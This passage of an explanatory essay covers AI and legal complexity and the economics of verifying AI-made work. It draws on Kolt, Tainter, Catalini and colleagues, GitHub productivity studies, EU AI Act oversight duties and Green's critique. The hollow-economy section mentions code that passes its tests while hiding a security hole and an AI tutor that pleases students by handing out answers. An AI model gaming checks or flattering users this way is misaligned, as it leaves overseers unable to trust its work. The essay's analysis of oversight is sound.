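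But hardly anyone reads statutes even now. Husted (2025) estimates that reading Ohio's rules would take 21 weeks. Most people rely instead on official forms, lawyers, trade associations or habit. AI could tell people which rules apply to them, and both Husted and the Emirati government want to offer tools that answer questions about the law. A correct answer in plain English would give the home baker better notice of the rules than millions of words she will never read.

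If the tool's answer is that she needs a licence, it can cite the section that requires one, and she or a lawyer can check it. It can't give a similarly short proof that no other rule applies, because a missed rule could be anywhere in the code. Even with a low error rate, a mistake becomes likely when many rules apply. If 200 rules affect a business and the tool has an independent 99% chance of being right about each one, it has only about a 13% chance of being right about all of them.

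Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to be bound by the answers. If the baker relies on the official tool's answer that she doesn't need a licence, the law could bar the state from fining her for not having one. This would also give the state a reason to test the tool thoroughly.

But even a perfect tool of this kind wouldn't show citizens how a law treats other people, which they need to know to judge whether it is fair. A baker could know exactly which subsidy she can claim and still not know that row 312 of the table gives ten times as much to one company in another town. Someone has to examine the whole table. Journalists and opposition parties could do this with AI, provided the government publishes the full text.

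### Laws that people could not understand

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what might happen if AI systems that generally outperform people wrote and enforced laws. These systems might change rules so quickly that nobody knew the current law, or justify decisions with reasoning that people couldn't follow. They might also set standards that only an AI system could meet, such as a duty to guard against an enormous number of risks.

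Kolt worries most about rules that adapt in real time. He draws on the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, who argued that law must be general, public and reasonably stable. If an AI system told the baker each morning what she was allowed to sell that day, she would have clear instructions but no rule she could plan around or compare with her neighbour's. Kolt argues that rules like this would amount to arbitrary power, not law. An AI tool that tells people which published rules apply to them is much less troubling, because those rules still exist independently of the tool.

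He also warns that the AI agents that draft laws and those that write court judgments might be built on the same few models. A bias in one of those models could then affect both the laws and how courts interpret them. He quotes a 2025 warning by Kulveit and colleagues that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans", so that people could no longer take part in it independently.

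These are possibilities, and Kolt doesn't try to predict when they might occur. He accepts that AI could also make laws more consistent, and notes that law has had to deal for centuries with corporations and governments far more powerful than any individual. But people work inside those organisations, and a court can ask them what a rule was meant to do.

### How much complexity can a society run?

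In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, which all take resources to maintain. Societies tend to start with the solutions that need the fewest resources and work best, so later additions bring smaller benefits. Eventually a society may use so much of its resources to maintain itself that it can't cope with a new shock and quickly loses much of its complexity, which Tainter calls collapse.

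His best-known example is the Western Roman Empire. Plunder paid for Rome's early conquests, but later emperors had to defend and govern the conquered lands out of yearly taxes. They debased the coinage and raised taxes just to keep what they already had.

Under this theory, it is hard to tell in advance whether a society has become too complex, because nobody has a common unit for complexity and its benefits. The eastern half of the Roman Empire also outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. Tainter later argued that it got through its seventh-century crisis by simplifying its army and administration. Other scholars doubt that "collapse" is the right word. *Questioning Collapse*, a book edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee and aimed mainly at the writer Jared Diamond, argues that many supposedly collapsed societies reorganised and carried on. More law can also bring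 benefits. Katz and colleagues attribute most of the growth they measured to the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it.

AI could make more complex sets of rules worth having by making rules cheaper to run. Suppose a government's *n*th rule brings a benefit of $1 million divided by *n* each year, so that the tenth is worth $100,000 and the thousandth $1,000. If each rule costs $1,000 a year to run, the government should stop at 1,000 rules. If AI cuts that cost by 90%, the limit rises to 10,000.

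But suppose half the original cost is for work that people must still do, such as hearing appeals and deciding whether a rule is still wanted. The cost per rule then falls only to $550, and the government should stop at about 1,800 rules. Even that may be too many, because the calculation ignores conflicts between rules. And if a government used AI to run 10,000 rules and the AI failed, the government could not afford to run most of them by hand.

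### Remedies

Ohio's experience shows that a mandate to simplify rules can make agencies reduce whatever the government counts. Such a target treats trivial and vital restrictions alike, and agencies may start with the easiest cuts. If Sanders and Schneier are right that the new detail will come from legislatures, the target also binds the wrong people. Husted made a similar complaint in an interview with Donaldson (2024), in *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code*, saying that legislators promise to remove rules but keep passing laws, each of which requires a new regulation.

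A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators vote to renew it, so the rules for abandoned lottery games would have disappeared without anyone having to search for them. With a ten-year limit, Ohio would have to review about 1.7 million words a year. One person could read that in about 120 hours, but would need far longer to find out whether each rule still worked. Legislators short of time might renew everything in a single vote, or let a useful protection lapse because they couldn't agree on a replacement.

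Some rules can be written so that a computer can check them. Suppose a law sets a licence fee of $50 for bakeries with fewer than ten employees and $100 for those with more than ten. A simple program would find that the law sets no fee for a bakery with exactly ten. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed a programming language for such laws, and report in *Catala* (2021) that translating the French rules on family benefits into it revealed a bug in the government's software. The method suits taxes and benefits, where most conditions depend on numbers or dates. It can't settle whether a baker took "reasonable care", and it could encourage legislators to replace such phrases with more tables of figures.

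Legislators could also be required to state a law's purpose in plain language. People could read and debate this statement even if they never saw the details, and judges could use it when the details were unclear. But if the statement overrode the details, agencies and judges would regain the discretion that legislators had tried to remove. The statement would also need a maximum length, because a requirement to be brief is not enough. Since 1946, US federal agencies have had to publish a "concise general statement" of the basis and purpose of each new rule, and some of these now run to hundreds of pages.

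A statement of purpose is more useful with worked examples, such as "Maria bakes at home and sells $15,000 of bread a year. She does not need a licence." Legislators can tell whether they agree with this example without tracing cross-references, and a computer can test whether a machine-readable version of the law gives the same answer. If a later amendment changes the result, someone has to either correct the amendment or openly change the example. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 used a similar method, following many of its sections with short illustrations of how they apply.

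## What happens to an economy that makes more than it can check?

Each company decides for itself how many programs, reports and contracts to make with AI, and how much of that work to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model where these decisions lead as AI gets cheaper. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They conclude that growth will depend on how much work people can verify, and that companies left to themselves will verify too little.

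### The measurability gap

In the model, each task in the economy has a number *i*, from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest. Automating task *i* costs *c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge AI can draw on. Companies use AI for a task when this cost is below the wage *w* they would pay a person. As *K* grows, every task eventually becomes cheaper to automate than to pay a person to do.

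Verifying a task costs *c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*)/*S*. Here *t*(*i*) is how long it takes to find out whether the work is good, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. An experienced checker can often tell sooner. People verify a task only if the cost is below *B*, the most anyone is willing to spend on checking it.

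The measurability gap is Δ*m* = *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub>, where *m*<sub>A</sub> is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people and *m*<sub>H</sub> is the share that people can afford to verify. The two cost limits divide work into four kinds, shown here for an imaginary economy of 100 tasks:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone: 30 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
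| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone: 20 | Pure tacit zone: 20 |

In an example with 100 tasks, AI is cheaper than people for 60 and people can afford to verify 50, so the gap is 10 percentage points. But nobody can afford to verify 30 of the 60 tasks that AI is likely to do, and these 30 make up the runaway risk zone. Another 20 tasks are in the pure tacit zone, where AI isn't cheaper and nobody can afford to verify the work. If checking those 20 became affordable, the gap would fall to −10 points, but the 30 tasks in the runaway risk zone would be just as risky. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from this zone, not from the gap.

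### How a company decides whether to check

Suppose an AI agent updates a billing program that many bakeries use. Each update has a 2% chance of a serious fault that would cost the bakeries $10,000, so the average harm per update is $200. A check costs $60 and catches four out of five of these faults, so it is worth making because it prevents $160 of harm on average.

But if the software company has to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the check saves it $40, and it will release the update unchecked. The check pays for itself only if the company bears at least 37.5% of the harm.

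In the paper's more general version, a company spends more on checking when it bears more of the harm or releases more work, and less when its AI is more reliable. Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. If only one update in 200 had a serious fault, the check would prevent $40 of harm on average, and nobody would gain from paying $60 for it.

### The hollow economy

When companies skip checks because other people bear the harm, faulty work accumulates. Catalini and colleagues fear a "hollow economy", in which measured output keeps growing while people get less of what they want. They give examples of work that scores well at first but causes harm later, such as a program that passes its tests but has a hidden security hole, or an AI tutor that pleases students by giving them the answers.

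They measure the waste as *X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the share of it that people verify, and *τ* is how closely the AI follows people's intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of AI work, half of it verified, and *τ* = 0.9, the waste is 50 units. The wasted work uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested.

The other 450 unverified units do what people intended, but in the model they add nothing to output either. That assumption is too harsh, because a correct invoice is useful even if nobody checks it. Kraishan found that AI-written code in public projects was about as sound, line for line, as code written by people. Counting good unchecked work would make a hollow economy less likely, though users would still struggle to tell which work was good.

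### Where future checkers come from

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. A junior lawyer may draft routine contracts for years before her firm trusts her to review other people's. If AI takes over the drafting, the firm saves money now but may have too few reviewers in fifteen years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

In their simplest equation, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. If routine work falls by three-quarters and no practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by three-quarters too. At a fixed wage, each check then costs four times as much. The change is slow enough to overlook. If experience fades by 10% a year, the cost of a check nearly doubles in the first ten years.

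Experts may also help replace themselves, because their corrections become training data for better AI. An expert who refuses to provide this data gains little if a competitor will sell the same knowledge.

There is some evidence that companies are hiring fewer juniors. The paper cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. It is too early to know whether this will leave a shortage of checkers.

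Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues that may help explain companies' choices. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. The data end in 2024, so the pattern may have changed with newer tools.

The paper's equations give conflicting results here. In one extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience. Someone with twice the experience checks in half the time but charges more than double per hour, so losing experience would make checks cheaper. But the argument about juniors depends on checks becoming more expensive. Experts' wages could still rise if there were fewer experts.

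### Liability and insurance as remedies

Catalini and colleagues want to make checking cheaper and preserve people's ability to do it. Monitoring tools could condense an AI agent's actions so that an expert can judge them quickly. "Flight simulators for work" could let juniors practise on invented cases, including disasters they might never meet on the job. But AI can also learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly, so simulators can't take people beyond what is already known.

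AI systems could also be more cautious when nobody can check them. An agent that pays a company's bills might hold an unusual payment instead of guessing. Governments could fund shared records of failures, since these help everyone but each company has little reason to publish its own failures.

Liability changes how much a company will spend on checks. If the billing company had to pay for all the harm from its updates, it would buy the $60 check, and no inspector would have to read the program. An insurer could have a similar effect by charging more to companies that check less. As with the warranties on loan bundles, the buyer doesn't have to find the flaw in advance.

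Catalini and colleagues predict that software companies will increasingly sell insured results. In February 2026, ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent after a certification process that included simulated attacks. Insurers need to know how often such systems fail before they can set a fair price, so Catalini and colleagues propose standard incident reports and records of what agents did. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks and that a few wealthy firms may dominate the market for guaranteed work.

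### How far to trust the model

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities from data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. So the model can show how a gap might widen, but not how wide it is now or how fast it is growing. Some of its main results follow from its assumptions. For example, they assume that computing power can grow without limit and human experience can't, so automation must outrun checking unless something else changes.

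In *Import AI 447*, Clark took the paper's warning seriously but wondered whether parts of the paper were "theory slop", because some of the economic theory read to him like AI-generated text included for show. The authors thank four AI models for their help and describe their own contribution as intent and verification. Most of the equations are simple enough for a reader to check, whoever wrote them.

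A more serious problem is the idea that human biology limits verification. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, says biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI's work. That may be roughly true of reading, but a computer checked the Riemann proof in minutes, while a person would need decades to read it.

The paper allows for this, and lists mathematical proofs as a case of "easy verification". But it also counts any check a machine can carry out as ordinary production. Under this definition, the verification that remains is almost necessarily slow, and the important question is how much work still needs it.

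Computer-checked proof makes work easy to check when people can state exactly what they want in far fewer words than the work itself. Pure mathematics suits this method best, although someone still has to judge whether the statement being proved is the right one. Sorting routines, compression programs and parts of operating systems can suit it too. AI makes such proofs easier to write, which moves some software out of the runaway risk zone.

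The exception doesn't cover whether a contract suits both sides or whether new employees can use a program. A business plan may have a precise target, such as a profit within five years, but nobody can prove in advance that the plan will meet it.

The model also assumes, pessimistically, that using AI to check AI makes systems drift from people's intentions much faster than human checking does, because the two AI systems share blind spots. But it doesn't estimate the size of this effect. In tests, AI models' errors overlap only partly, so a second AI reviewer would still catch some of what the first one missed.

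### Why more code has not meant much more software

If people limit how much AI-made work an economy can use, large gains in production should shrink before they reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

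The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program published for people to use.

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
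| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish releases themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for this effort. At that elasticity, if 1% more code would normally raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if the effort at that stage stayed the same.

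Checking is only part of that effort. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that AI does badly. Developers also have to polish a product and find out what customers want. The researchers inferred the elasticity from how the gains shrank between stages, not from records of how people spent their time, so we can't use it to work out how much of the bottleneck is checking.

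Other explanations are possible. AI agents tend to write more lines for the same job, so some of the extra code may be padding. Quartz (2026) points out that code can take weeks or months to reach users, and that the study leaves out companies' internal software. Developers may also use AI for experiments they never intend to release.

The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased, and a growing share of them get hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them; the data don't show which. People also have limited time for apps, however good the new ones are.

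These findings are better evidence for a human bottleneck than for a hollow economy. In a hollow economy, companies would release the extra work unchecked, but here most of the gain disappeared before release. An app that nobody downloads also harms few people. But companies can get past a bottleneck by checking less, as He and colleagues found at a company where output doubled and there was less human review. Catalini and colleagues also cite Google reports that link greater AI use to less stable software delivery, though this correlation doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

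### What EU law asks of human overseers

Governments can also require people to supervise AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's credit or help judges interpret facts and law. The article would probably cover a model that helps a court fill gaps in a contract, but it doesn't cover most AI-written software and private contracts.

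Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

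The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone.

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that duties like these work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what most of them require, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. The duty can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can defend the system by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions and blame that official when something goes wrong.

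Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. To test the oversight of a system that sorts job applications, an agency could plant known mistakes among real decisions and count how many the overseers catch.

Article 14 partly answers Green's argument, because it requires oversight to be effective and mentions automation bias. But it doesn't set the share of mistakes an overseer must catch, and people who know about a bias can still have it. Green was writing about government algorithms, before AI agents could write whole programs. His argument is probably stronger for large programs, because nobody can read a million lines of code before approving them, while an official can read a job application.

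### Signatures, liability and limits

Requiring someone to sign off on AI's work makes that person responsible for it, but doesn't give them more time to check it. An engineer who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The signature is better evidence that the work was checked if the law also limits how many changes one person may approve, or if the engineer has to judge only a short specification and a computer checks the rest.

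Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. It can choose the cheapest way to prevent that harm, such as more tests, a proof or a simpler product. But someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the company, which is difficult when many people each lose a little or when the damage takes years to appear.

The company also has to be able to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the company can expect to pay only $1,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It will therefore spend too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer can estimate the risk and afford the claim.

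A limit on unchecked work applies before any harm occurs. Catalini and colleagues derive one by choosing the most waste people will tolerate and calculating how much AI work that allows. For example, if a hospital will accept ten faulty discharge letters a month and 1% of its AI-written letters are faulty, it could send 1,000 a month unchecked. If staff checked half the letters and caught every fault in that half, the hospital could send 2,000.

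To set such a limit, the hospital has to know how often the letters are faulty, which it can estimate by having staff closely examine a random sample. It also has to make sure that nobody counts a letter as checked after only glancing at it.

Liability works better for a billing error, because the customer can trace the loss and the company can repay it. A limit makes more sense for software that controls a power grid, where a fault could cause more harm than any company could pay for. A signature can supplement either, as long as the signer has time to examine the work and the authority to refuse it.
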